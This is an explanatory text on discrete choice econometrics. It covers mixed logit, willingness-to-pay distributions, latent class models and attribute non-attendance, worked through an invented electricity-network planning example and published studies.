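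Mixed logit estimates can be unstable when the model is fitted with too few simulation draws. McAuliffe, Galligan and colleagues (2016), in *Factors influencing job preferences of health workers providing obstetric care*, asked 1,972 health workers in Malawi, Mozambique and Tanzania to choose between jobs. They fitted a model with eight random coefficients, adding 500 draws at a time, and the estimates for Malawi did not stabilise until they reached 3,000 draws.

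A hierarchical Bayesian analysis can fit the same model without maximizing a likelihood. The researcher specifies prior beliefs about the means and spreads of the coefficients in the population. The computer then draws coefficients for each respondent, given their answers and the current population distribution. Next it draws a new population distribution, given everyone's coefficients, and repeats the two steps. After many rounds, the draws describe both the population and the individuals. The researcher has to check that the draws have settled into a stable distribution, and the priors can influence the results when the sample is small.

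### What the approximation theorem promises

Mixed logit is known for its flexibility largely because McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that under mild conditions it can approximate the choice probabilities of any model in which people maximize a random utility as closely as desired. For a close approximation, the researcher may need to add terms such as squares and products of the attributes, and to choose the distribution of the coefficients freely.

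The theorem proves that a good mixed logit exists, but the planner's version may not be one. McFadden and Train point out that the theorem gives no practical guidance on which distribution to use or how many terms to include. It also doesn't guarantee that the data can determine the estimates.

*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows that, for a fixed list of options, a mixed logit without the extra terms can approximate every possible mix of preference rankings only if, in general, the number of attributes is at least the number of options minus one. The planner's three attributes are therefore enough for four plans, but with more plans the model can't represent some preferences. For example, suppose a plan is exactly halfway between A and C, at $6 with a three-hour outage and a gap of 3.5 hours. Under her formula, its utility is halfway between theirs for every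 person, so the model can't represent someone who likes compromises and ranks it above both. A separate constant for that plan could raise its utility, but only for everyone at once. Adding all the squares and products of the attributes would give her nine terms, which is generally enough for ten plans.

### When the bill coefficient comes close to zero

Many researchers give every coefficient a normal distribution. Suppose the planner does this and estimates a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for the bill's coefficient. Zero is two standard deviations above the mean, so 2.3 percent of people appear to like paying more.

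The larger problem is that when she divides by this coefficient, the resulting willingness to pay has no mean. Someone with a bill coefficient of −0.01 would pay $20 a month to avoid an hour of outage, and someone with −0.001 would pay $200. Half as many people have coefficients between −0.001 and −0.0005 as between −0.002 and −0.001, but they would pay twice as much, so each group adds about 15 cents to the population average. Each further halving adds about the same amount again, without limit. Positive coefficients near zero pull the average toward minus infinity in the same way.

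Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, proved a general version of this result. If the density of the cost coefficient is above zero at zero, willingness to pay has no finite mean. A normal distribution has this problem even if it is cut off at zero, as does a uniform distribution that ends at zero. A triangular distribution that ends at zero gives a finite mean but an infinite variance.

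Simulation hides the fact that the mean does not exist, because a computer always returns some average. Daly and colleagues simulated the value of an hour of travel time ten times, using a normal cost coefficient and ten million draws each time. The ten averages had a mean of £1.88 and a standard deviation of £6.57. When they cut off the most extreme 1 percent of values, the average settled at about £7.24, but that figure depends on the cutoff they chose. The median does exist and was about £5.60. In the planner's example, with the outage coefficient fixed at −0.20, the median is $1.94.

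Even a plain logit has a similar problem. Carson (2019) shows that the standard error of a willingness-to-pay ratio is undefined, because sampling error leaves some chance that the true cost coefficient is arbitrarily close to zero. The delta method gives a finite standard error only because it is an approximation.

Normal distributions can also imply implausible preferences. In Malawi, the estimates of McAuliffe and colleagues imply that only 78 percent of health workers would prefer double the base salary to one and a half times the base salary. The other 22 percent are unlikely to prefer earning less. Some may have ignored the difference in pay, and a normal distribution has to spread their preferences across both sides of zero.

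### Remedies and their costs

A lognormal distribution, with its sign reversed, keeps every bill coefficient negative and gives a finite mean. But many people can still be close to zero. If the bill coefficient has an average size m and a standard deviation s, and varies independently of the outage coefficient, the mean value of an outage hour is

$2 × (1 + (s/m)²)

With m = 0.10 and s = 0.05, this is $2.50. If s is 0.20, it is $10, although the average coefficients haven't changed.

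*A new empirical approach for mitigating exploding implicit prices* (Crastes dit Sourd, 2023) found such inflation in real surveys. It compared models on four datasets, about coffee, chicken, forests and floods. With correlated coefficients, the lognormal model fitted best overall on all four, but it gave much higher average values than a flexible model in money units, up to 1,311 percent higher for flood protection in France. The lognormal model's good fit is therefore not enough to justify using its mean.

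The simplest remedy is to fix the bill coefficient at one value for everyone. The mean value of an outage hour is then $2, and dividing by the bill coefficient causes no trouble. But fixing the coefficient assumes that a dollar matters equally to rich and poor. *Flexible Mixed Logit with Posterior Analysis* (Richter and Weeks, 2016) found that among British electricity customers, the bill coefficient was −0.129 for people with incomes below £10,000 and −0.020 for those above £60,000. With a fixed coefficient, differences in sensitivity to the bill may appear as differences in how much people care about outages.

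The planner can instead estimate willingness to pay directly, by rewriting her formula in money units:

V = −λ(C + w_R R + w_G G)

Here λ is the size of a person's bill coefficient, and w_R and w_G are the dollars they would pay for an hour off the average outage and an hour off the gap. She chooses distributions for w_R and w_G directly, so if she picks ones with finite means, the problem of dividing by something close to zero disappears. The two forms give identical results in a plain logit but usually not in a mixed logit, because a normal distribution for w_R implies a different shape for the coefficient on R.

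However, models in money units often fit worse, because they are less able to represent people who barely notice the price. The method also helps prevent unreasonably high values only for the money attribute used as the unit. The car survey had both a purchase price and a running cost, and when Crastes dit Sourd estimated values in terms of one, average values in terms of the other could still be unreasonably high.

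His own remedy is a lognormal distribution shifted away from zero, which keeps everyone's sensitivity to price above a floor. It fitted almost as well as the ordinary lognormal, and its average values were about 7 percent above those of the model in money units. But the floor comes from his formula rather than from the data. When he estimated the shift freely from the data, part of the distribution crossed zero in all four main datasets, so again no mean existed.

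For the network, money units seem the best starting point, with a fixed bill coefficient as a check. If the two give very different averages, the planner should report both, along with the medians.

She also needs distributions for the other attributes. In Train's (2010) *Individual-Level Parameters*, some anglers like having a campground at a fishing site and others dislike the crowds, so a distribution that includes both positive and negative values makes sense. Nobody wants a longer outage, so a one-sided distribution suits *R*. The distribution for the gap should allow for people who don't care about it at all, which a lognormal can't do.

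### When careless answers look like different tastes

People who dislike long outages may also dislike wide gaps, so the coefficients may be correlated. A model with three random coefficients has three correlations to estimate, and one with eight has 28. McAuliffe and colleagues found that including all 28 improved the fit significantly in all three countries.

Coefficients can also be correlated because respondents differ in scale. Suppose a careful respondent has coefficients of −0.20, −0.40 and −0.10 for the bill, the outage and the gap, and a hurried one has −0.05, −0.10 and −0.025. Both would pay $2 to avoid an hour of outage and $0.50 to narrow the gap by an hour. A mixed logit with independent coefficients that included these two people would also have to include someone with the careful person's bill coefficient and the hurried person's outage coefficient, who would pay $0.50 to avoid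 an hour of outage, and someone with the reverse combination, who would pay $8.

Allowing correlations fixes this, but we still can't tell how much of the variation comes from carelessness and how much from taste. Some researchers add a separate random scale to the model, but Richter and Weeks explain that even this can't separate the two. When the model is written in money units, differences in scale affect λ but not the dollar values, provided the rest of the model is right.

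Developers have started to use mixed logit in training language models. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) add it to direct preference optimization in *MixDPO*, but let only the strength of preferences vary. They report a gain of 11.2 points in overall performance on one small model. For the network, their assumption would mean that everyone ranks Plans A and C in the same order, with some people surer than others, so the model couldn't represent a public that disagrees about fairness.

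### Working back to one person

After estimating the population's distribution, the planner can work out where a particular respondent probably lies in it. She takes draws from the distribution and weights each by the probability it gives to that person's answers:

estimate for person i = Σ L(choices of i | βᵣ) βᵣ / Σ L(choices of i | βᵣ)

In the population where one in five people have a gap coefficient of −0.25 and the rest have zero, the respondent who picked Plan C over A and over B would give those answers with probability 0.556 if she is in the minority and 0.161 if she isn't. Her answers therefore raise the chance that she is in the minority from 20 to 46 percent. Her estimated coefficient is −0.116, or $1.16 for an hour of gap. If she had picked C over A in eight such tasks, the chance would be 96 percent and the estimate $2.39.

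Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, inferred customers' tastes in this way from their choices of electricity supplier. Each estimate is an average over everyone who would have given the same answers. In the two-task example, the estimate is −0.116, but nobody has that coefficient. Bayesian estimates are also averages of this kind, according to the lecture slides *Mixed Logit Models*.

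Individual estimates therefore vary less than people's actual preferences do. Daly and colleagues warn against treating the narrower spread as an improvement, because it leaves out the uncertainty about each person's preferences. They also warn against dividing one estimated coefficient by another, since each is an average and the ratio of two averages is not the average ratio.

### What burying power lines is worth in Britain

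Richter and Weeks used mixed logits in money units, together with individual estimates, to recalculate values that had informed a real decision. In 2008, the research firm Accent surveyed electricity customers for Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, which was setting what regional network companies could spend from 2010 to 2015. The data cover 2,002 customers, who each completed six tasks. Every task offered the current service and two alternatives, described by five attributes:

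- the share of overhead lines in national parks and other scenic areas moved underground each year (0 to 5 percent, currently 1.5);
- the number of customers affected by major storms (from 20 percent fewer to 20 percent more);
- the number of major electricity sites exposed to flooding (850 to 1,000);
- the share of vehicles and mobile generators replaced to reduce carbon emissions (0, 5 or 10 percent);
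- the annual bill (from 10 percent lower to 30 percent higher).

The table shows what an average customer would pay per year for two of the improvements under four models. A higher log-likelihood means a better fit.

| Model | 1.5 points more undergrounding (£) | 10% fewer customers affected by storms (£) | Log-likelihood | Total value of the undergrounding (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 2.11 | 1.99 | −10,792 | 56.6 |
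| Random scale only | 0.80 | 0.81 | −10,221 | – |
| Mixed logit | 1.96 | 1.78 | −9,759 | 52.8 |
| Mixed logit with random scale | 0.77 | 0.79 | −9,137 | 21.8 |

Letting tastes vary across respondents greatly improves the fit but lowers the estimated value of undergrounding by only 7 percent. Adding random scale cuts the estimate by more than half. Richter and Weeks conclude that Ofgem, which had used a plain logit, probably allowed too much spending on undergrounding.

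The better fit doesn't prove that the lowest figure is right. To save computing time, they allowed no correlations between the coefficients except those that random scale creates. A mixed logit with all 28 correlations might fit as well and give a different value. Their comparison with Ofgem's decision is also unclear, because they label the £56.6 million an annual value but set it beside an allowance of £60.6 million for five years.

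The reported spread of values is harder to trust than the averages. For undergrounding, the mixed logit without random scale gives a standard deviation of 0.67, which Richter and Weeks treat as pounds. That would mean only 0.2 percent of customers put a negative value on undergrounding. But under the setting they chose, their formula seems to give the standard deviation in units of utility. Dividing 0.67 by the bill coefficient of about 0.135 converts it to roughly £5, which raises the share with a negative value to about 35 percent.

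The same doubt applies to their individual estimates, which they used to calculate a total for each company. They added up only the positive values and scaled the sum to the company's customer base. If a third of customers really put a negative value on undergrounding, leaving them out would overstate what the public as a whole would pay.

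## Finding groups with latent classes, and choosing between the two models

A mixed logit usually describes disagreement as a smooth spread, but the public may divide into camps. A latent class model assumes that people belong to a few unobserved groups, each with its own coefficients, and estimates the groups' sizes and coefficients together. The researcher has to choose the number of groups instead of a distribution for the coefficients.

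### Two classes behind one average

Suppose the planner's respondents come from two classes. The last column shows the average of the two classes' coefficients, weighted by class size. These averages are exactly the coefficients in the formula she has used so far.

| | Class 1 (60%) | Class 2 (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill coefficient | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Outage coefficient | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
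| Gap coefficient | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Value of an outage hour ($ a month) | 1.43 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Value of an hour of gap ($ a month) | 0.07 | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| Utility of Plan A | −1.22 | −1.42 | −1.30 |
| Utility of Plan B | −1.32 | −1.52 | −1.40 |
| Utility of Plan C | −1.73 | −1.03 | −1.45 |

Class 1 ranks the plans A, B, C, and the average coefficients give the same order. Class 2 ranks Plan C first, and its lead over Plan A is worth $9.75 a month to them. The overall shares of choices barely show this difference, because the two classes together would split 36, 32 and 32 percent among the three plans, almost exactly as the single formula predicts. A single logit fitted to these people's answers would give coefficients close to the average but not identical, because choice probabilities aren't linear in utility.

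The last column's value for an hour of gap is a ratio of averages. If the planner instead averages what people would pay, she gets 0.6 × $0.07 + 0.4 × $2.75 = $1.14, which is above the $0.80 at which Plan C becomes better than Plan A. Which plan is better therefore depends on how she weighs the classes, and no estimation method can determine those weights.

### From answers to classes

The latent class likelihood has the same structure as the mixed logit's, with a sum over classes in place of the integral. For a person who answers T tasks,

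P(i₁, …, i_T) = Σ_q π_q × L(i₁ | β_q) × … × L(i_T | β_q)

where π_q is the share of people in class q, β_q is that class's set of coefficients, and L is the ordinary logit probability.

Many programs maximize this with the expectation-maximization procedure, which alternates between guessing who belongs where and re-estimating the classes:

1. Start with a guess at each class's size and coefficients.
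2. For every respondent, work out the probability of belonging to each class, given the answers.
3. Fit a separate logit for each class. Every respondent's answers count in every class, in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Set each class's size to the average of its probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the likelihood stops rising.

Suppose a respondent faces eight tasks like the choice between Plans A and C and picks C in six of them. A member of class 1 picks C with probability 0.375 and a member of class 2 with probability 0.596, so a class 2 member is about 6.7 times as likely to pick C six times out of eight. The probability that she belongs to class 2 therefore rises from 40 to 82 percent. In step 3, her answers count 0.82 toward class 2 and 0.18 toward class 1. For someone who picks each plan four times, the probability of being in class 2 only rises from 40 to 43 percent,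 so his answers are almost no help in classifying him.

### Letting membership depend on location or income

The class shares can differ between people with different characteristics. With two classes, the probability that person n belongs to class 2 is another logit:

π_n2 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₀ + θ₁z_n)))

Let z be 1 for people in the worst-served tenth of districts and 0 for everyone else. If θ₀ is −0.53 and θ₁ is 1.24 (invented, like the rest of the example), class 2 contains 67 percent of people in the worst-served districts, 37 percent of the others, and 40 percent of people overall. Income can enter the model the same way. In the Australian study of drugs for rare diseases, Vargas and colleagues found that people with higher incomes were more likely to be in the class that cared most about strong evidence than in the largest class.

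*Energy justice and citizens' willingness to participate* (Martinez-Reyes, Hernández and de Vries, 2026) applied such a model to 768 people in Baja California and Southern California. Each respondent chose six times between taking no part in a local energy project, adopting sustainable measures at home, and serving as a local leader for five hours a week. The projects also differed in who received free solar panels and who picked the recipients. Asterisks mark coefficients that were not significant at the 5 percent level.

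| Coefficient | Plain logit | Class 1 (34%) | Class 2 (54%) | Class 3 (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures at home, compared with no part | 1.05 | 2.78 | 0.79 | −0.95 |
| Local leader, compared with no part | 0.12 | −0.87 | 0.74 | −2.86 |
| Panels for the 30% who struggle most with bills, compared with 5% | 0.38 | 0.40* | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Panels for all homes without electricity, compared with the same 5% | 0.25 | −0.34* | 0.44 | −0.03* |

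Just over half of people are clearly in favor of becoming local leaders and the rest are against, some strongly, but the plain logit estimates mild support overall. Weighting the three class coefficients by class size gives an average of −0.23, which has the opposite sign to the plain logit's estimate. The apparent public support for households without electricity also comes from class 2 alone.

Age was the strongest predictor of class membership. For someone over 65, the odds of being in class 2 rather than class 1 were about a ninth of those for someone under 25.

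### How many classes to allow

More classes always fit at least as well, so researchers need a penalty for complexity. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k × ln(N)

Here k is the number of estimated parameters, N is the sample size, and lower values are better. The Akaike criterion replaces ln(N) with 2, so it tends to favor more classes. In the planner's model, each further class adds three coefficients and a class share. With 600 respondents, a third class would have to raise the log-likelihood by 12.8 points to lower the BIC, but by only 4 points to lower the Akaike criterion. Researchers disagree about whether N should count people or choices. If each respondent makes eight choices, counting choices raises the required increase for the BIC from 12.8 to 17 points.

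The usual test, which compares a model with a simpler version of itself, doesn't work here. Greene and Hensher (2002) point out in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis* that setting a class's coefficients to zero leaves a class of people who choose at random, rather than removing the class.

Martinez-Reyes and colleagues tried two, three and four classes. Four had the lowest BIC, but they reported three because these were easier to interpret and the difference in BIC was not substantial. That choice is defensible for describing a population, but less so for producing a score, because merging two groups may hide a conflict between them. They also didn't try five classes, which might have had an even lower BIC. The planner should keep adding classes until the BIC clearly rises.

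A model with a low BIC can still contain a class that is too small or too extreme to use. Shen, Sakata and Hashimoto (2006), in *A Comparison between Latent Class Model and Mixed Logit Model*, fitted three classes to the choices that 467 people near Osaka made between monorail, car and bus. In the smallest class, which held 14 percent of respondents, the constant for the monorail was 19.3 with a t-statistic of 0.02. These people took the monorail almost regardless of its features, so any large number would have fitted equally well. The value does no harm in a description of the class, but using it in a score would let one feature outweigh all the others.

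The estimation can also stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Greene and Hensher found that good starting values seem to be crucial. The planner could run the procedure from 50 random starts, keep the solution with the highest likelihood, and check that several starts reach it. She should match classes across runs by their coefficients, since class 1 in one run may be class 2 in the next.

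### A class is not a kind of person

Once the classes have names, they start to look like real groups. Martinez-Reyes and colleagues call theirs passive, optimistic and skeptical citizens. In their conclusion, they describe the optimistic class as "the largest demographic group", the youth. But about a third of that class is 45 or older, and about a third of respondents under 45 belong to the other two classes.

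The planner could easily make the same mistake with location. Most people in her worst-served districts are in class 2, but because these districts hold only a tenth of the population, 83 percent of class 2 lives elsewhere. If she looked only at these districts, she would miss most of the people who care about the gap.

Assigning each person to a single class makes things worse. *Understanding Preferences for Preconception Care in Australia* follows the common practice of placing respondents in their most probable class and then comparing the demographics of the classes. If the planner did this with eight choices between Plans A and C, she would put about a quarter of respondents in the wrong class, and Class 2 would shrink from 40 to 32 percent. Better-chosen tasks would reduce the error, but she can avoid it by keeping each respondent's class probabilities. The average of respondents' highest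 class probabilities is also a useful check. *Preferences for TB treatment and support delivery models*, a study from South Africa, used it alongside the information criteria to judge the number of classes. In the planner's case, this average would be only 75 percent.

The number of classes also depends on the study, so it isn't a fixed property of the population. *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision‐Making*, which covers two experiments on primary care, found that two classes fitted best for an acute health problem and three for a routine examination. If tastes vary smoothly, a latent class model approximates their distribution with a few points, and a larger sample will usually support more of them.

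Some classes may differ mainly in how carefully people answered. In the study by Vargas and colleagues, the class that favored higher government spending had weak coefficients throughout. Its largest coefficient was 0.41, compared with 3.41 and 2.23 in the other two classes. Its members tended to have less education and lower health literacy than members of the largest class. Vargas and colleagues suggest that these people took a higher total cost to mean that more patients would get treatment, but many of them may have found the tasks confusing. The planner can check whether two classes differ only in scale by comparing their willingness to pay. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of 28 choice experiments, found that 15 used a mixed logit and ten used latent classes, but only one analyzed differences in scale.

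### Which model fits better

Greene and Hensher made an early direct comparison, using 274 New Zealand drivers who each chose 16 times between types of road. Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with two surveys around Osaka. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) is the most thorough comparison. It uses GPS records of 373 people's trips and a survey of 2,147 people in the UK about COVID-19 vaccines. The table shows the log-likelihoods, and all its latent class models have three classes.

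| Data | Plain model | Mixed logit | Latent class |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand roads | −4,095 | −3,595 | −3,533 |
| Osaka, first survey | −2,853 | −2,321 | −1,955 |
| Osaka, second survey | −2,792 | −2,391 | −1,714 |
| GPS trips | −3,236 | −2,251 | −2,552 |
| Vaccines | −11,059 | −9,584 | −9,780 |

(For the vaccines, all three models build on a nested logit, a variant that lets similar options compete more closely.)

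Latent classes did better than mixed logit in the three older comparisons and worse in the two recent ones. Most of this difference probably comes from which coefficients could vary between people in each mixed logit. Shen and colleagues let only the time coefficients vary, while their latent classes could differ on everything, including a basic liking for the monorail. Hess and van Cranenburgh let nearly all the coefficients vary in both models, and the mixed logit fitted better with fewer parameters (22 against 44 for the trips).

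The New Zealand result is closer than it looks, because the latent class model had 23 parameters and the mixed logit had only seven. The mixed logit had no more parameters than the plain logit because Greene and Hensher tied the spread of each time coefficient to its mean. The BIC favors the latent class model if N is the number of people, and the mixed logit if N is the number of choices. Greene and Hensher called the comparison inconclusive.

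Two models can both fit well and still disagree about values, which matters more for a score. On a two-lane road, the New Zealand mixed logit gave an average value of NZ$7.36 for an hour of travel time. The three latent classes gave values of $3.39, $7.33 and $1.26, which average about $3.60 when weighted by class size. In health research, *Japanese value set for the Functional Assessment of Cancer Therapy Eight Dimension* gives the worst possible state of health a score of −0.21 with four latent classes and −0.60 with a plain logit, on a scale where full health is 1.

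Results from one model can also support results from the other. Vargas and colleagues estimated a normal distribution for the cost coefficient with a mean of −0.007 and a standard deviation of 0.009, which implies that about 22 percent of people prefer higher government spending. That result alone could be an artifact of assuming a normal distribution. But their latent class model also puts 21 percent of people in a class with positive cost coefficients, so the pattern is probably in the data, whatever its cause.

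### Why a better fit may not predict better

Hess and van Cranenburgh held back some people and some choices for testing, and measured the average probability that each model assigned to the option a person chose.

| Forecast | Plain model | Latent class | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, new people | 0.778 | 0.766 | 0.739 |
| Trips, people whose earlier trips are known | 0.774 | 0.825 | 0.857 |
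| Vaccines, new people | 0.336 | 0.334 | 0.335 |
| Vaccines, last task, given five earlier answers | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.465 |

For people whose earlier choices were unknown, the plain model did as well as the others or better. The other models did better once they could use a person's earlier choices. For a single choice between A and C by a stranger, the planner's two classes give Plan C a probability of 46.4 percent, and the single formula gives 46.3. The two classes have an advantage only with repeated choices, because they help explain why the same person keeps choosing C. This kind of consistency accounted for more than 90 percent of the improvement in fit in every model that Hess and van Cranenburgh tested, but it doesn't help predict one choice by a stranger.

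It can even do harm, because if people repeat a choice out of habit, the model treats the repetition as a difference in taste and exaggerates how much tastes vary. When Hess and van Cranenburgh shortened the trip records, the mixed logit scored better than the plain logit on single choices at ten trips per person but worse at fifteen. The planner's eight tasks are fewer than ten and so on the safer side, though the turning point may well be different in a survey.

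One result favors the richer models for scoring unusual plans. Everyone in the vaccine survey finished with the same extreme task, in which the free vaccines had long waits and the paid ones had high fees. The plain model predicted that 83 percent would choose a free vaccine, while the mixed logit correctly predicted 72 percent. The latent class model was almost as accurate. Hess and van Cranenburgh caution that this is a single task and that fatigue may have affected the answers because it always came last.

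### Other differences between the models

Latent classes are easier to explain. A planner can tell a board that 40 percent of customers would pay $2.75 for an hour off the gap and the rest would pay almost nothing, whereas a standard deviation of 0.05 means little to most people. Latent classes also suit a public in which some people don't care about an attribute at all, because researchers can fix that attribute's coefficient at zero in one class.

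Neither model handles small minorities well. A normal distribution smooths a distinct group of 5 percent into the tail of everyone else's preferences. A latent class model can separate the group in principle. But in a sample of 600, the group has only 30 people and 240 answers, and the BIC may well favor merging it with a larger class. If the planner expects such a group, recruiting more of its members will help more than changing the model.

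The amount of data she needs depends on how much detail she wants. Each new class adds a full set of coefficients to estimate, while a mixed logit without correlations has only a mean and a spread for each attribute. Computing is less of an obstacle. The latent class likelihood is a short sum, so each run is fairly quick, but she should do dozens of runs. A mixed logit requires simulation, and Hess and van Cranenburgh used 5,000 draws per person.

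### Spread inside the classes

Researchers can also combine the two models. *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity* sets out a latent class model in which coefficients vary between the members of each class. The likelihood is then a weighted sum of mixed logits:

P(i₁, …, i_T) = Σ_q π_q ∫ L(i₁ | β) × … × L(i_T | β) f_q(β) dβ

where f_q is the distribution of coefficients inside class q. In the network example, the gap coefficient in class 2 could average −0.11 and still range from mild to intense concern. This is more believable than two groups of identical people, but the data may not be able to tell variation inside classes from variation between them.

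Soliño and Farizo (2014), in *Personal Traits Underlying Environmental Preferences*, show how fast such a model grows. They asked 2,224 people in Spain about a forest program and fitted both a mixed logit and a hybrid with six classes. The mixed logit gave a coefficient of 0.025 for each new job. In the hybrid, this coefficient ranged from −0.084 to 0.226 across the classes, and one class appeared to prefer higher taxes. The hybrid has more than a hundred class-specific coefficients and spreads, and in one class it fits the choices almost perfectly, which may indicate overfitting. Soliño and Farizo wanted to understand how personality relates to preferences, not to calculate willingness to pay, and the model is better suited to that purpose than to producing a score.

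### A rule for a study that feeds a score

The planner should choose the model by what it does to the ranking of plans, and only then by fit:

1. Fit a plain logit, a mixed logit in money units, and latent class models with a rising number of classes to the same answers. Let the same coefficients vary in each.
2. Score a set of realistic plans with every model, and score them separately for each latent class.
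3. If the classes rank the leading plans differently, use the latent class model, provided that the classes reappear from different starts and in random halves of the sample, hold at least a tenth of respondents each, and differ in willingness to pay and not only in scale. The tenth is a rule of thumb.
4. If the classes agree on the ranking or fail those checks, use the mixed logit, as long as its average values don't depend heavily on the chosen distribution.
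5. Add spread inside the classes only if it improves predictions for tasks that the estimation left out and the results stay stable.

In the invented example, the two classes disagree about Plans A and C, so the planner would use the latent class model if it passed the checks. She should then store each plan's score separately for each class, because a single average would hide that 40 percent of her customers rank Plan C first.

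## Detecting attributes that respondents ignored

Many respondents choose without considering every attribute they are shown, which researchers call attribute non-attendance. Someone who never reads the bottom row of the table, for example, chooses as if the fairness gap didn't exist. The models so far don't allow for this, because they assume that respondents weigh the bill, the average outage and the fairness gap against one another in every task. In the two-class example, 60 percent of the planner's customers would pay only $0.07 to reduce the gap by an hour. Before she uses that number in a score, she needs to know whether those customers don't mind the gap or didn't look at it.

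### Why people skip an attribute

One reason respondents ignore attributes is the effort of reading them. Lew and Whitehead, in *Attribute Non-Attendance as an Information Processing Strategy in Stated Preference Choice Experiments*, trace this idea to Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, the view that people choose sensibly within limits of time and attention. On this account, a respondent keeps reading only while the next attribute seems worth the effort. Lew and Whitehead cite an early study in which people ignored more attributes as the survey became more complex.

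Other people skip a row because it's irrelevant to them, or ignore the bill in protest because they think someone else should pay. The levels can also be too close to matter. A person may reasonably ignore the gap when it is six hours under one plan and seven under the other, but consider it when the choice is between one hour and eight.

In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) asked German tourists why they had ignored attributes when choosing between Danish fishing sites. They concluded that researchers shouldn't treat all the reasons alike. According to *Decision heuristic or preference?*, a later study of British health service managers, between 13 and 84 percent of the tourists who ignored an attribute did so because it was unimportant to them.

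### What ignoring the bill does to the value of an hour

Suppose 30 percent of respondents ignore the bill and the rest have the planner's coefficient of −0.10. A single logit has to describe both groups with one number, which will be close to the average:

0.7 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.07

The outage coefficient is still about −0.20, so avoiding an hour of outage now appears to be worth 0.20 / 0.07 = $2.86 a month instead of $2. The apparent value of reducing the gap by an hour rises from $0.50 to $0.71. If 37.5 percent of people ignored the bill, that value would reach $0.80, and Plan C would tie with Plan A even though nobody cared more about fairness.

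Ignoring the gap has the opposite effect. If 30 percent of people ignore the gap and everyone reads the bill, reducing the gap by an hour appears to be worth $0.35. People who ignore everything and click at random shrink all three coefficients by roughly the same proportion, so they distort the ratios much less.

These figures assume that the same people ignore the same attribute throughout the survey. Mariel, Hoyos and Meyerhoff (2013), in *Stated or inferred attribute non-attendance?*, simulated surveys in which 20, 40 or 60 percent of the answers ignored one of four attributes. Only that attribute's coefficient was wrong when the same respondents ignored it every time. If the answers that ignored it were instead scattered across all respondents, every coefficient was wrong, and so were the estimates of willingness to pay for attributes that everyone had considered.

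### Asking people what they ignored

The simplest method is to ask respondents which attributes they ignored, either once at the end of the survey or after every task. A single question at the end is quick, but it can't show that someone ignored the gap in three tasks out of eight. Asking after every task can, but it would add 24 items to the planner's survey and may prompt people to read rows they would otherwise have skipped.

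Researchers usually set an attribute's coefficient to zero for anyone who reports ignoring it. In the simulations by Mariel and colleagues, this recovered the true coefficients in both kinds of survey, but the simulated respondents always reported correctly which attributes they had ignored.

Real respondents do not reliably report which attributes they ignored. Kemper, Popp and colleagues (2024), in *A Query Approach to Modeling Attendance to Attributes in Discrete Choice Experiments*, had Americans choose between packages of chicken breast. After each choice, one group marked every attribute as "ignored" or "considered", while another listed up to three thoughts in their own words. The first group reported considering the carbon footprint in 54 percent of tasks, but the second mentioned it in only 9 percent. For price, the figures were 84 and 67 percent. The true rates probably lie in between,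 because people may tick "considered" to seem diligent, and the second group wrote barely more than one thought per task.

People also tend to exaggerate how much they ignored. Lew and Whitehead describe a transport survey in which respondents who said they had ignored an attribute still reacted to it, though more weakly than others did. Analysts can estimate a separate coefficient for these respondents instead of assuming it is zero. A harder problem is that what respondents say they ignored and what they choose may share a cause. Someone who thinks remote districts deserve no special help will both choose cheap plans and say they ignored the gap, so their statement doesn't explain their choices.

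### Inferring it from the choices

The most common alternative, the equality-constrained latent class model, needs no extra questions. Respondents in each class ignore a different set of attributes. The coefficients are the same in every class, except that those for ignored attributes are zero. With k attributes there are 2^k possible patterns, so the planner's three attributes give eight. In the invented example below, 30 percent of people ignore the bill, 10 percent ignore the outages and 40 percent ignore the gap, each independently of the others.

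| Attributes ignored | Bill coefficient | Outage coefficient | Gap coefficient | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | β_C | β_R | β_G | 37.8% |
| Bill | 0 | β_R | β_G | 16.2% |
| Outage | β_C | 0 | β_G | 4.2% |
| Gap | β_C | β_R | 0 | 25.2% |
| Bill and outage | 0 | 0 | β_G | 1.8% |
| Bill and gap | 0 | β_R | 0 | 10.8% |
| Outage and gap | β_C | 0 | 0 | 2.8% |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2% |

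The researcher estimates the three coefficients and the class shares together by maximum likelihood. A respondent who reacts to the bill and the outages but picks the narrower gap no more often than by chance probably belongs in the fourth row.

The number of patterns doubles with each new attribute, so a survey with six attributes has 64, many of which would describe almost no respondents. Most researchers therefore keep only some of the patterns, and Lew and Whitehead complain that few explain how they chose them. Researchers can also assume, as in the table, that respondents ignore each attribute independently. They then estimate one probability per attribute, which for three attributes means three probabilities instead of seven free class shares. But people who skip the outage row may be more likely to skip the gap row just below it.

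A different method uses a mixed logit to estimate a likely range for each respondent's coefficient on an attribute, and assumes that the person ignored the attribute if the range is wide relative to its average. Mariel and colleagues tested this on their simulated data. With the best cutoff for each case, the method classified at least 90 percent of respondents correctly when people were consistent about what they ignored, but never much more than 80 percent when what they ignored varied by task. The best cutoff also depended on how many people ignored the attribute, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. When 60 percent of people ignored the attribute, the cutoff suggested by the method's inventors classified only 43 percent of respondents correctly.

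### Watching where people look

Eye tracking does not rely on respondents' memories. A camera records where a respondent's gaze rests, and researchers count the pauses, called fixations, on each attribute. In *Lost in the crowd?*, 32 people chose between conventional and complementary medicine in tasks of increasing complexity. All 32 looked at every attribute in one of the simplest tasks, but only 17 did so in one of the two most complex tasks and 16 in the other.

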